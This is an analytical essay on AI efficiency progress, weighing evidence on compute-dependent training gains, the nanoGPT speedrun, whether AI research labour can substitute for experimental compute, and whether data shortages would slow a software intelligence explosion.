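Sanderson and colleagues also tried to separate compute-dependent gains from compute-independent ones, first by classifying well-known methods from published results. Their compute-dependent group included the Transformer (20x to 50x), mixture-of-experts models (7x to 11x) and sparse attention (4.8x to 7x), which saves work by having each token look at only some of the earlier ones. They rated rotary encoding and layer normalisation, at about 1.7x each, as compute-independent.

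They then tested several of these methods with nanoGPT, a compact public program for training small language models. They trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters and compared how many steps each version needed to match the loss of a plain baseline.

| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84x | 1.42x |
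| Rotary encoding | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| All three together | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |

The combined gain of 3.5x is close to fourfold, but it was measured only in the smaller model. The same three methods gave 1.8x in a model with about twice as many parameters, whereas a compute-independent gain would have stayed the same. Every run also stopped after 50,000 steps, though the full-size nanoGPT model needs about 600,000 to finish learning. Short runs may favour methods that mainly speed up early learning, and two model sizes are too few to show whether the gain would level off or keep shrinking in larger models.

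The combined gain was close to the product of the individual gains, unlike in the ablation experiments. Results for the same method differ between studies. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 1.44x gain from rotary encoding and cite earlier work that found 1.1x to 1.3x. A method's measured gain seems to depend a lot on the model it is used in and the length of the text.

The evidence for compute-dependent methods is weaker still. Multi-query attention is designed to speed up inference (running a finished model) by letting the parallel parts of the attention mechanism share some of their stored data. In the original 2019 experiments, it made each step of text generation about 12 times as fast and barely changed training time. Sanderson and colleagues measured only training, so they couldn't detect the method's main benefit. The rise from 0.67x to 0.93x shows that it did less harm in the larger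 model, but not that it would ever make training more efficient.

The results for the larger model are also hard to reconcile. The baseline reached a loss of 3.54, multi-query attention just under that, and sparse attention 3.42. A method that ends with a lower loss than the baseline should have a gain of at least 1x by the study's definition, but the table lists both methods at slightly below 1x. If the losses are right, sparse attention already helped at 110 million parameters, which would be better evidence that its gain grows with scale than the reported 0.96x.

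### The dispute over mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only one or a few of them. The model can then have far more parameters without doing more operations per token. Neither study tested this design, and they differ on how large the gain is and whether it depends on scale.

Gundlach and colleagues assume a gain of 2x at every scale. They treat this as an upper limit, because several papers that compared mixture-of-experts models with ordinary ones at equal compute found gains of around 2x or less. Sanderson and colleagues get their 7x from Google's Switch Transformer, which learned about seven times as fast as an ordinary model that did the same number of operations per token. Their 11x comes from DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Meta's similarly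 capable Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that these two models differ in much more than their use of experts. In another of their examples, a smaller DeepSeek model matched one of Meta's with 40% of the compute, a gain of 2.5x, which is closer to Gundlach and colleagues' estimate.

No single number may describe the gain from mixture-of-experts models, because Krajewski and colleagues reported in a 2024 study that the models' advantage over ordinary Transformers widens as model size and training budget grow. Gundlach and colleagues cite that study and accept that the gains from newer recipes, which increase the number of experts with scale, may depend on compute. They leave those recipes out because they fall outside the period studied.

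If the gain does grow with scale, the compute-independent share of progress is even smaller than the decomposition suggests, because only the measured 1.33x of the 2.6x would remain. But the total would rise to about 12,000x, much closer to the older estimate of 22,000x, because the gain at the 2023 scale would be 7x instead of 2x. Scale therefore remains important either way, but the dispute makes the figure for compute-independent methods less certain.

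### A contest at a fixed scale

Both studies started from a list of methods that were already well known, so they could easily have missed many small improvements. The nanoGPT speedrun doesn't have this problem. It is a public contest in which anyone can submit code, and the winner is whoever trains a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a set of web text in the least time, using eight H100 chips. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

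The NanoGPT speedrun's starting code took 45 minutes in May 2024. METR (2026) analyzed every record and found that by March 2026, 36 people had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup with no increase in hardware or model size. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025 before it began to fall again.

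Much of the 31x speedup came from catching up with existing methods. METR attributes 6.7x to ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0x to ideas they adapted substantially, and only 1.6x to ideas that began in the contest. Early record-setting runs, for example, used rotary encoding, which developers elsewhere had already adopted. The 31x speedup in under two years is therefore a poor guide to how fast people discover new methods.

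*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by a member of the team behind the ablation experiments, estimates that the contest's methods improved on those of 2019 by about 1.6x a year in operations saved. It also finds that nearly all the time saved in the contest came from doing fewer operations, and that using the chips better contributed only about 1.1x.

This rate implies a gain of about 6.8x from 2019 to 2023, compared with 2.85x in the ablation experiments. The author suspects that some contest methods work only for small models or for this particular test, but also that the experiments missed some real innovations.

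Some direct evidence shows how well the methods carry over to larger models. Contestants in a second track, for a model of 350 million parameters, got most of their early improvement by copying what had worked in the smaller one. The gains look only slightly smaller at 1.5 billion parameters. The method that has carried over most successfully is Muon, an optimiser invented for the contest, which developers later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale. Fine adjustments to the learning rate, for instance, may suit only one size of model.

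Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote nanoGPT, has used many of the contest's methods to train a model as good as the largest GPT-2. In a January 2026 note quoted by Willison (2026), he puts the cost at about $73, compared with $43,000 in 2019. This is a 600-fold reduction in seven years, or 2.5x a year. Chips became roughly ten times cheaper per operation over about the same period, so everything else, including better training text, accounts for around 60x, or 1.8x a year.

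Progress in the contest sped up sharply in 2026. By October the record was 39.9 seconds. That month, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut it to 6.7 seconds, about 400 times faster than the original code. The new method uses the computer's CPUs, which had been mostly idle, to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text. The table lists which tokens most often follow a given sequence, and the model learns how much weight to give these hints.

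This is an ingenious way to reach the target, but it may help large models much less. The table covers far more text than the small model trains on, including some passages that appear in the test. On several of these, such as extracts from *Moby-Dick*, the hints reduced the loss from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2. Brunborg says that most of the improvement comes from more ordinary text, such as stock phrases in advertisements, but a large model that has read trillions of tokens has probably learned many of those phrases already. A count of the model's training operations would also leave out most of the work of building the table.

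### How long a compute-independent 4x would take

At the speedrun's long-run rate of 1.6x a year, efficiency rises fourfold in about three years. The ablation study's prediction for small models, 2.85x in four years, implies that a fourfold gain would take a little over five years. Estimates that combine all kinds of progress range from four to sixteen months for the same gain. A fourfold gain that does not depend on compute therefore looks achievable, but it would take several years at the historical pace.

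A fourfold gain would also have to come from many methods. The newer Transformer components that Gundlach and colleagues tested give only 2.7x, even on the more favourable measurement. Better data, with a gain of up to 3x, would bring the total above 4x if the gains multiplied and the data helped as much in large runs. Both conditions are doubtful. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* calls data one of the clearest cases of an innovation whose value depends on scale.

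A faster pace is possible if the contest's recent acceleration reflects methods that are better in general. The record time halved between March and October 2026, and the hints then cut it by another factor of six. But the comparison of contest methods in larger models only goes up to 1.5 billion parameters and predates those records, so it can't show whether the newest gains are independent of compute or only suited to a very small model.

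## Can more research labour make up for a shortage of compute for experiments?

At the historical pace, a compute-independent fourfold gain takes several years. AI systems that can do researchers' work might bring it sooner, because a company can run many copies of them. But researchers test their ideas by training models, and getting more chips for those tests is much harder. The main attempt to measure how easily labour can replace compute at AI companies produces opposite results, depending on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models.

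### Why research needs compute

No theory reliably predicts whether a change to a training method will help. Researchers find out by training models with and without the change, usually starting with small models because large runs are expensive.

Small tests can be misleading. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares 11 optimisers and reports much smaller gains over the standard AdamW than earlier work claimed.

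The researchers found that most of the claimed speed-ups disappeared once they tuned every optimiser's settings with equal care. Rankings also often changed during a run, so stopping early could mean picking the wrong optimiser. Even for the best optimisers, the speed-up shrank as models grew, falling to 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

Barnett's catalogue of 36 methods gives some idea of how much compute testing takes. Among the methods that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled every year. But a developer limited to the total compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips, could still have developed half of the 36. Progress therefore seems unlikely to stop completely without more chips, though Barnett counted the methods and did not measure the size of their gains.

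### A formula for labour and compute

Economists use production functions to describe how inputs combine into output. The one that dominates this debate has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = (a·L^p + (1 − a)·C^p)^(1/p)

Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, L is research labour and C is compute for experiments. All three are relative to today, so each starts at 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters compared with compute. The number p sets how easily one can replace the other, with an elasticity of substitution of 1/(1 − p).

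Suppose compute (C) stays at 1 while labour (L) grows. If p is negative, L^p shrinks towards zero and progress (Y) approaches a ceiling of (1 − a)^(1/p). With a = 0.5 and p = −0.5, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2), or 4, so even unlimited labour could not make progress more than four times as fast. If p is −0.2 instead, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32.

As p approaches zero, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = L^a · C^(1 − a), which has an elasticity of 1 and no ceiling on the progress that more labour can bring. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has used weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With compute fixed, ten times the labour gives 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times the progress, and fourfold progress takes 4^(1/0.55), or about 12, times the labour. If p is positive, the elasticity is above 1 and labour replaces compute even more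 easily.

| p | Elasticity | Progress with 10x labour | Progress with 100x labour | Ceiling | Labour needed for 4x progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Greenblatt's weights) | 1 | 3.5x | 12.6x | none | 12x |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0x | 7.7x | 1,024x | 20x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8x | 6.0x | 32x | 27x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4x | 3.9x | 5.7x | 117x |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3x | 3.3x | 4x | no amount is enough |
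| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x | no amount is enough |

All rows except the top one give labour and compute equal weight. The "4x" here is a research speed-up, not a fourfold gain in training efficiency.

The result also depends on the weights given to labour and compute, which Ho and Whitfill infer from spending in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. A company that minimises its costs will spend on each input in proportion to how much that input adds, and they guess that compute takes 59% to 75% of research spending at AI companies. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, the Cobb-Douglas function gives only 2.2x progress for ten times the labour, and fourfold progress takes 64 times the labour instead of 12. This method assumes that companies know how much each input adds, because their spending reflects what they believe.

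### Speed limits and the case against them

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) sets out the objection that compute will hold AI research back, then argues against it. In its simple form, the objection is that machine learning research relies on experiments, so once AI researchers are making the best possible use of the available chips, adding more researchers achieves nothing, and progress slows because new ideas get harder to find.

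The more precise form of the argument uses the CES (constant elasticity of substitution) formula, in which p reflects how easily labour can replace capital. Researchers at Epoch AI pointed to a 2014 study that put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. That corresponds to a p of about −0.4, which would limit the speed-up from adding labour alone to about 6x. According to Davidson, economists' estimates of p range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies limits between about 2x and 100x.

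Davidson gives seven reasons to doubt that these numbers apply to AI research, several of which concern the estimates themselves. Confounding factors and poor data make the estimates unreliable, and they often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. AI could multiply research labour by thousands or more, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. The table shows why extrapolating is risky. With ten times the labour, p = −0.1 and p = −0.5 give fairly similar results (3.0x and 2.3x), but their ceilings are 1,024x and 4x.

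Most estimates also cover short periods, and estimates over longer periods tend to give values of p closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms can't make good use of a sudden surplus of workers, but eventually invent production methods that can. Davidson argues that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. As an extreme illustration, he imagines vast numbers of AI systems reasoning through a neural network's arithmetic instead of running the experiment. This would save no compute, because the AI systems also run on chips.

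Manufacturing data measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much progress would speed up if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast. The survey is small and the case hypothetical, but it suggests that better researchers could have an effect that the economic estimates leave out.

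Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, as long as the experiments don't require more capable models. A sceptic might reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative. Davidson answers that such experiments became much rarer over the past ten years, because the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is a good argument that near-frontier experiments aren't strictly necessary, but it is weaker than it looks, because gains that depend on compute could have kept the measured rate of progress up even if researchers were finding new methods more slowly.

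Davidson gives more weight to how low the implied speed limits are. A limit below 10x seems implausible to him, and one below 30x somewhat so, because abundant labour could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software. He bases this partly on conversations with AI researchers, and accepts that a sceptic could still hold that the limit is low.

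His remaining argument is that the CES formula treats research as a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Developers may have several routes to better AI, such as extrapolating from small experiments, improving the software around a model, or having models produce their own training data, and could take whichever one compute limits least. The objection succeeds only if compute limits all of them.

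Davidson concludes that p is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that a shortage of compute would then make little difference until labour had grown enormously. That is fair for a tenfold increase in labour, which, with equal weights on labour and compute, gives 2.8x progress at p = −0.2 and 3.2x at p = 0 (Cobb-Douglas). But with a thousandfold increase the gap is already large, at about 10x versus 32x.

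He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, despite compute bottlenecks, at 10–40%. He defines this as effective training compute rising at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. That is more than eight successive fourfold gains, so even someone who thinks an explosion very unlikely could expect a single fourfold gain.

### Two estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the manufacturing figures with an estimate based on data from AI companies. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

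Their method looks at how companies respond to prices. If wages rise compared with the price of compute, a company that minimises costs will use more compute per employee, and it will shift further the more easily compute replaces labour. This gives the equation

ln(C/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage, r is the price of a unit of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu took wages from company accounts where they could, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. For the price of compute they used the cost of renting chips. They also allowed for lasting differences between companies.

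In this baseline version, they estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. This would make labour a very good substitute for compute. With equal weights on the two, ten times the labour would give about 4.6 times the progress, and adding more labour could keep raising progress without limit.

Their other version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its models. Better algorithms don't raise this number, because they make the experiments and the largest training runs more efficient by the same factor. The estimate of σ in this version was −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds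 nothing unless the number of experiments also increases.

The two versions give different results because one uses the price of compute and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on it. They must have been using compute in place of labour, so the two look like substitutes. But the largest training runs grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments even as these became more expensive, so they evidently couldn't replace them with staff.

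Random error can't explain the gap between the two estimates. Moving each towards the other by two of the wider standard errors would put the baseline at 1.27 and the near-frontier estimate at 0.74, still on opposite sides of 1. But the baseline estimate is sensitive to the data and method used. It falls to 1.49 in data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, which would make labour and compute mild complements. The near-frontier estimates stay close to zero or below it in all of these checks.

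That consistency may come from a weakness in the data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments per company the same every year, even though they wanted to measure the effect of changes in that number. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

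The assumption also undermines their main reason for doubting the baseline. They argue that if the baseline were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change the estimate of σ, and it does. But in their data, research compute is training compute divided by three, so adding training compute puts the same quantity on both sides of the equation. That alone could change the estimate.

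Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They read Whitfill and Wu's results as evidence against a software intelligence explosion if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs, and say nobody yet knows whether it does. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, but these experiments may become less informative as the largest models grow.

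### Why history can't separate the two inputs

The deeper problem is that companies added staff and chips at the same time. In the CES formula, doubling both L and C doubles Y whatever the value of p. If staff and chips had always grown at exactly the same rate, no one could estimate from past data how well one replaces the other.

In practice, compute grew somewhat faster than staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites growth of about 2x to 3x a year in the staff of leading AI companies from 2023 to 2025, and of about 3.3x a year in the world's stock of AI chips. Larger training runs, better data and new methods also arrived in those years. None of these companies increased its research labour a hundredfold while its stock of chips stayed the same, which is the case that matters for AI systems that do research.

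Chan and colleagues point out that this can also inflate estimates of what research effort achieves, by crediting researchers with gains that depended on larger training runs.

Experiments could separate the effects of labour and compute. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising both labour and compute, perhaps using AI labour instead of people to save money. Their cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

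Such a survey could help to estimate the weights but would be little help in estimating p. With equal weights, doubling labour alone gives 1.41x progress under Cobb-Douglas and 1.37x at p = −0.5. No manager could tell these apart, although Cobb-Douglas implies that more labour can bring unlimited gains, while p = −0.5 implies a ceiling of 4x. An experiment useful for estimating p would have to change the ratio of labour to compute by a factor of a hundred or more.

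A small test from October 2026 addresses the question more directly by having an AI system think more for each experiment. In *TasteVal* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5.0 had to keep working between experiments until it had generated at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This version also searched the literature much more widely. It was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the same model at its ordinary maximum effort, but the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. Total cost was 53% higher.

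AI labour and experiments compete for the same chips, so using more AI labour leaves less compute for experiments. OpenAI evidently thinks the trade is worthwhile. It reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

### If better methods depend on growing compute

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) work out what would happen if research labour had no effect. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

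In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms, A. Algorithms improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) · E^λ

E is compute for experiments, λ sets how much extra compute speeds up research, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. When E grows steadily, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast. Compute then drives progress both by making training runs larger and by making possible the experiments that improve methods. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon also halves.

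This conclusion follows from assuming that compute is the only input to research, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues did check another part of the model, and found that the time horizon rose with training compute at a similar and fairly constant rate on logarithmic axes in two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. But that would also be true in many theoretical models where labour drives research.

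To estimate the effect of a slowdown, they used OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI systems that complete month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For a success rate of 80%, the delay is seven years. These dates already conflict with recent progress, since Chan and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. Unless the growth rate of compute has also roughly doubled, the strict link between compute growth and task length no longer holds.

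The model also gives a rough estimate of how long a fourfold efficiency gain would take if experimental compute stopped growing. Whitfill and colleagues estimate recent algorithmic progress at 3.5x a year, or 4x in 13 months, and use 0.95 for λ/β. If λ is 1, the first fourfold gain after the freeze would take about 2.5 years and the next almost 11. If λ is 0.5, they would take about 1.6 and 3.4 years. A fourfold gain is therefore possible even when only compute drives research, but each further one would take longer.

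Researchers might also respond to a freeze by looking for different kinds of methods. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the field may have found so many methods that favour large training runs because its training runs kept growing.

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model with a Cobb-Douglas function. Halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. They give labour a weight of two-thirds and cite Ho and Whitfill, who gave that weight to compute. Correcting this would bring the result closer to 50%. Labour makes so little difference partly because Whitfill and colleagues assume that it grows only 1.6x a year, as OpenAI's staff did. AI systems could increase it much faster. Because a Cobb-Douglas function puts no ceiling on output as labour grows, enough extra labour would make up for any slowdown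 in compute, but it would not if p were negative.

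## Could a shortage of data slow progress?

Researchers also need data, and a company that automates its research can't always produce more of it. Developers pre-train language models on text written by people and use reinforcement learning to train them on tasks that a computer can check. Models can also learn from feedback on real work, though the results may take months to appear. Compute can partly make up for scarce text, and AI labour can produce many more checkable tasks, but neither does much to speed up feedback from slow work.

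### How much text is left

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast when training datasets would become as large as the stock of public human writing. Their first version predicted that high-quality text would run out in 2026, according to Fortune (2024). In a 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the pages indexed by search engines hold about 510 trillion tokens, with an interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They assumed that 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to use and that developers can get more out of it by training on it several times, which put the effective stock at around 300 trillion tokens. Datasets were growing 2.4x a year, so a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

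The one large training dataset with a known size in 2026 is well short of 300 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained the bigger version of its V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. Meta used 15 trillion for Llama 3 in 2024, and growth of 2.4x a year would have brought that to about 86 trillion by 2026. Even at that rate, getting from 33 trillion to 300 trillion would take another two and a half years. Other companies may be closer to the limit without disclosing it.

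A data shortage can also slow progress before the text runs out. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that limits on the quantity and quality of text already reduce the gains from larger pre-training runs. It says that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace of progress in 2025.

Paying people to write more text would be expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Training on private messages and closed social media might delay the shortage by a year and a half, but it would violate users' privacy. AI systems can write far more cheaply. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, though it is less clear how much a model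 can learn from such text.

### Getting more from the same text

The simplest way to get more from a dataset is to train on it more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that repeating text for up to four passes is nearly as good as using fresh text, but that the benefit of further passes shrinks quickly.

Larger models may benefit less. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and adapted the usual scaling law to their results:

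L = E + A/N^a + B/(D + η·D′)^b

D is the amount of fresh text, D′ is the amount of repeated or paraphrased text, and η is the value of each repeated or paraphrased token compared with a fresh one. As D′ grows, η falls, so the total benefit approaches a limit. For models with 20 tokens of fresh text per parameter, the fitted formula implies that unlimited repetition is worth at most about 4 times the original text at 600 million parameters, but only 0.6 times at 70 billion. The second figure is an extrapolation to a model more than a hundred times larger than any in the experiments. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) uses a different formula but also finds that the harm from repetition grows faster in larger models.

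Developers can get by with even less text if they have spare compute. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for the best model they could train on 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute. With ordinary settings, models with too many parameters or too many passes over the data fitted the training text too closely and became worse at predicting new text. The researchers prevented this by using up to about 30 times the usual amount of weight decay, a standard technique that pulls parameters towards zero during training. They also trained groups of separate models, called ensembles, and averaged their predictions.

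They measured data efficiency, which is how many times more text the standard method would need to match each result.

| Method | Data efficiency | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one model of 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09x | Trained model |
| Strong weight decay, one model of unlimited size | 2.29x | Extrapolation |
| Ensemble of five models of 1.4 billion parameters | 3.75x | Trained models |
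| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 5.17x | Extrapolation |

The extrapolated gains were similar with up to 1.6 billion tokens, although DeepSeek's dataset is about 20,000 times larger than that.

These gains save text by using more compute, so they are very different from compute-equivalent gains. If each of the five models made 16 passes over the text, as the team's rule for ensembles suggests, training them took about 1.3×10^20 FLOP. For 200 million tokens, the Chinchilla rule recommends a model with about 10 million parameters, and training it for one pass would take about 1.2×10^16 FLOP. The ensemble therefore used roughly 10,000 times as much compute. This could be worthwhile for a company with plenty of chips and little text, but it doesn't help one that wants better models from the same compute.

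Kim and colleagues report an even larger saving for mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models, each given 4 billion tokens of extra training, beat a single model given 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5x gain. But the single model used default settings, and a better-tuned one would probably have narrowed the gap. At 4 billion tokens, using smaller batches alone produced about 40% of the ensemble's improvement over the default settings.

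Another option is synthetic data, which is training data generated by AI systems. In a follow-up paper, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each of their documents 32 times. Adding the rewrites to the original text improved a 300-million-parameter model as much as having 1.48x as much original text would have. The gain rose to 1.80x when Llama instead added explanations of how each part of a document led to the next.

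Some of this benefit may come from Llama's training on Meta's much larger dataset. The researchers have evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, but they didn't train the text generator on their own limited data. The gain may also fade as models grow, since Qin and colleagues found that paraphrases then lose value faster than repeated text does. They extrapolate that paraphrasing stops helping at about 7 billion parameters. But their paraphrases came from a weaker model than Llama 3.1 8B, so better ones might still help larger models.

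### How much past progress came from data

Trend estimates count better data as algorithmic progress because it doesn't add to training compute. Millidge suggested in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* separating the effects of data and algorithms by training old and new model designs on both old and new datasets.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment of this kind with public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. In training runs of 10^19 FLOP, the newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12x and the newer design 3.7x. The two gains overlapped. Multiplying them would give 44x, but the measured joint rate of 1.57x a year comes to only about 15x over six years.

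The experiment used small models and fairly easy benchmarks, and careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to absorb poor text. It also mainly tested better ways to select existing web pages. AI researchers could probably speed up that work, because they can filter text in many ways and train small models to see which version is best. But filtering doesn't create new text, so its benefits must eventually shrink.

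The experiment left out data from paid experts, which Millidge considers a major source of recent progress. AI companies pay doctors and other specialists to write questions with worked answers, and they buy detailed copies of websites and other software for models to practise on. If this data produced much of the measured gain, the historical trend partly reflects growing spending on expert labour.

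Suppose efficiency rises 3x a year, and half of that growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from growing purchases of data. Without those purchases, efficiency would rise only 1.7x a year, and a fourfold gain would take 2.5 years instead of 1.3. The true share is unknown, but a forecast that credits the whole trend to researchers will overestimate what more AI researchers could achieve, unless AI systems can also replace the experts who supply the data.

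### Tasks that a computer can check

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The task, its scoring program and the software around it make up an environment.

The main shortage is in the variety of training tasks. Forethought says skills learned in training environments still seem to transfer poorly to other tasks. To automate AI research, a company might therefore need environments for most parts of the job. Programming tasks are plentiful, but there are few recorded examples of skills such as choosing a promising experiment.

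AI labour can help produce more environments, since it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. Compute then turns each environment into a large amount of experience. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from the news publication Transformer, gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. This approach works well for games, mathematics and programming, where checks are quick and reliable, but it is harder to write a program that judges a business plan.

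Companies still rely on people for many environments and examples. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models, and the startup Mechanize makes programming tasks from existing software. Forethought argues that data will get harder to improve once it is as good as the best human work, because AI systems will then have to create better examples than any that exist. They could do this by thinking for longer or by setting themselves harder problems, but both would take compute.

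### Why Forethought expects only a slowdown

Forethought nevertheless concludes that data shortages won't prevent a software intelligence explosion on existing chips. Better methods achieve the same performance with less compute and data, so this kind of progress doesn't require ever larger datasets. Researchers can also use the same data in every experiment.

Forethought expects two slowdowns, one from the difficulty of improving on the best human data and the other from a "paradigm tax" on new methods. Today's models understand the Transformer partly because people have written millions of explanations of it and programs that use it. A method that AI systems had just invented would have no such literature, so the systems would have to write one or learn to manage with fewer examples.

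Progress can still accelerate despite either problem if the problem makes every step harder by the same proportion. Suppose successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If data problems made each take 50% longer, they would take 18, 12 and 8 months, so progress would be slower but still accelerate. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

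The argument depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. If it grew by half with each step, the same three improvements would each take 18 months, and progress would no longer accelerate. Forethought's view that the handicap won't keep growing is based on judgement rather than measurement.

The trend that Forethought extrapolates comes from studies that mostly measured savings in compute, but its argument also needs AI systems to learn from less data. Forethought says it is unclear how much better language models have become at this. The ensemble experiments did reduce the data needed, but they used thousands of times more compute, which would not be available if the supply of chips stayed fixed. Forethought also accepts that a shortage of data could significantly delay the start of an explosion, because AI systems must first become good enough to do the research.

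### Feedback from slow work

The strongest objection concerns work outside AI companies. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise. Learning more from each example wouldn't solve this, because in most cases the relevant data doesn't exist. *Human, all too human* makes the related point that AI systems can surpass human knowledge only by trying new things and finding out whether they work.

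Forethought replies that a good way of learning can carry over to new subjects even when a trained model does not. AlphaZero's method worked for both chess and Go, although a network trained on one couldn't play the other. AI systems might therefore develop an efficient way of learning on digital tasks, then use it to learn a job from about as much experience as a person needs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would provide more than 300 years of experience. Some companies would at first refuse to share such recordings, but Forethought expects AI companies to persuade them with money or control over the data.

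This answer is good for jobs made up of short tasks but weaker for long projects. Three centuries of experience in four-month pieces don't include any two-year project from start to finish. AI systems could run thousands of projects at once, but they would still have to wait for the results, and the wait is longer if each attempt depends on the results of the last. Five successive attempts at a six-month project take two and a half years, however many copies of the AI system are available. Simulations can shorten the wait only if they are accurate enough to predict the real outcome.

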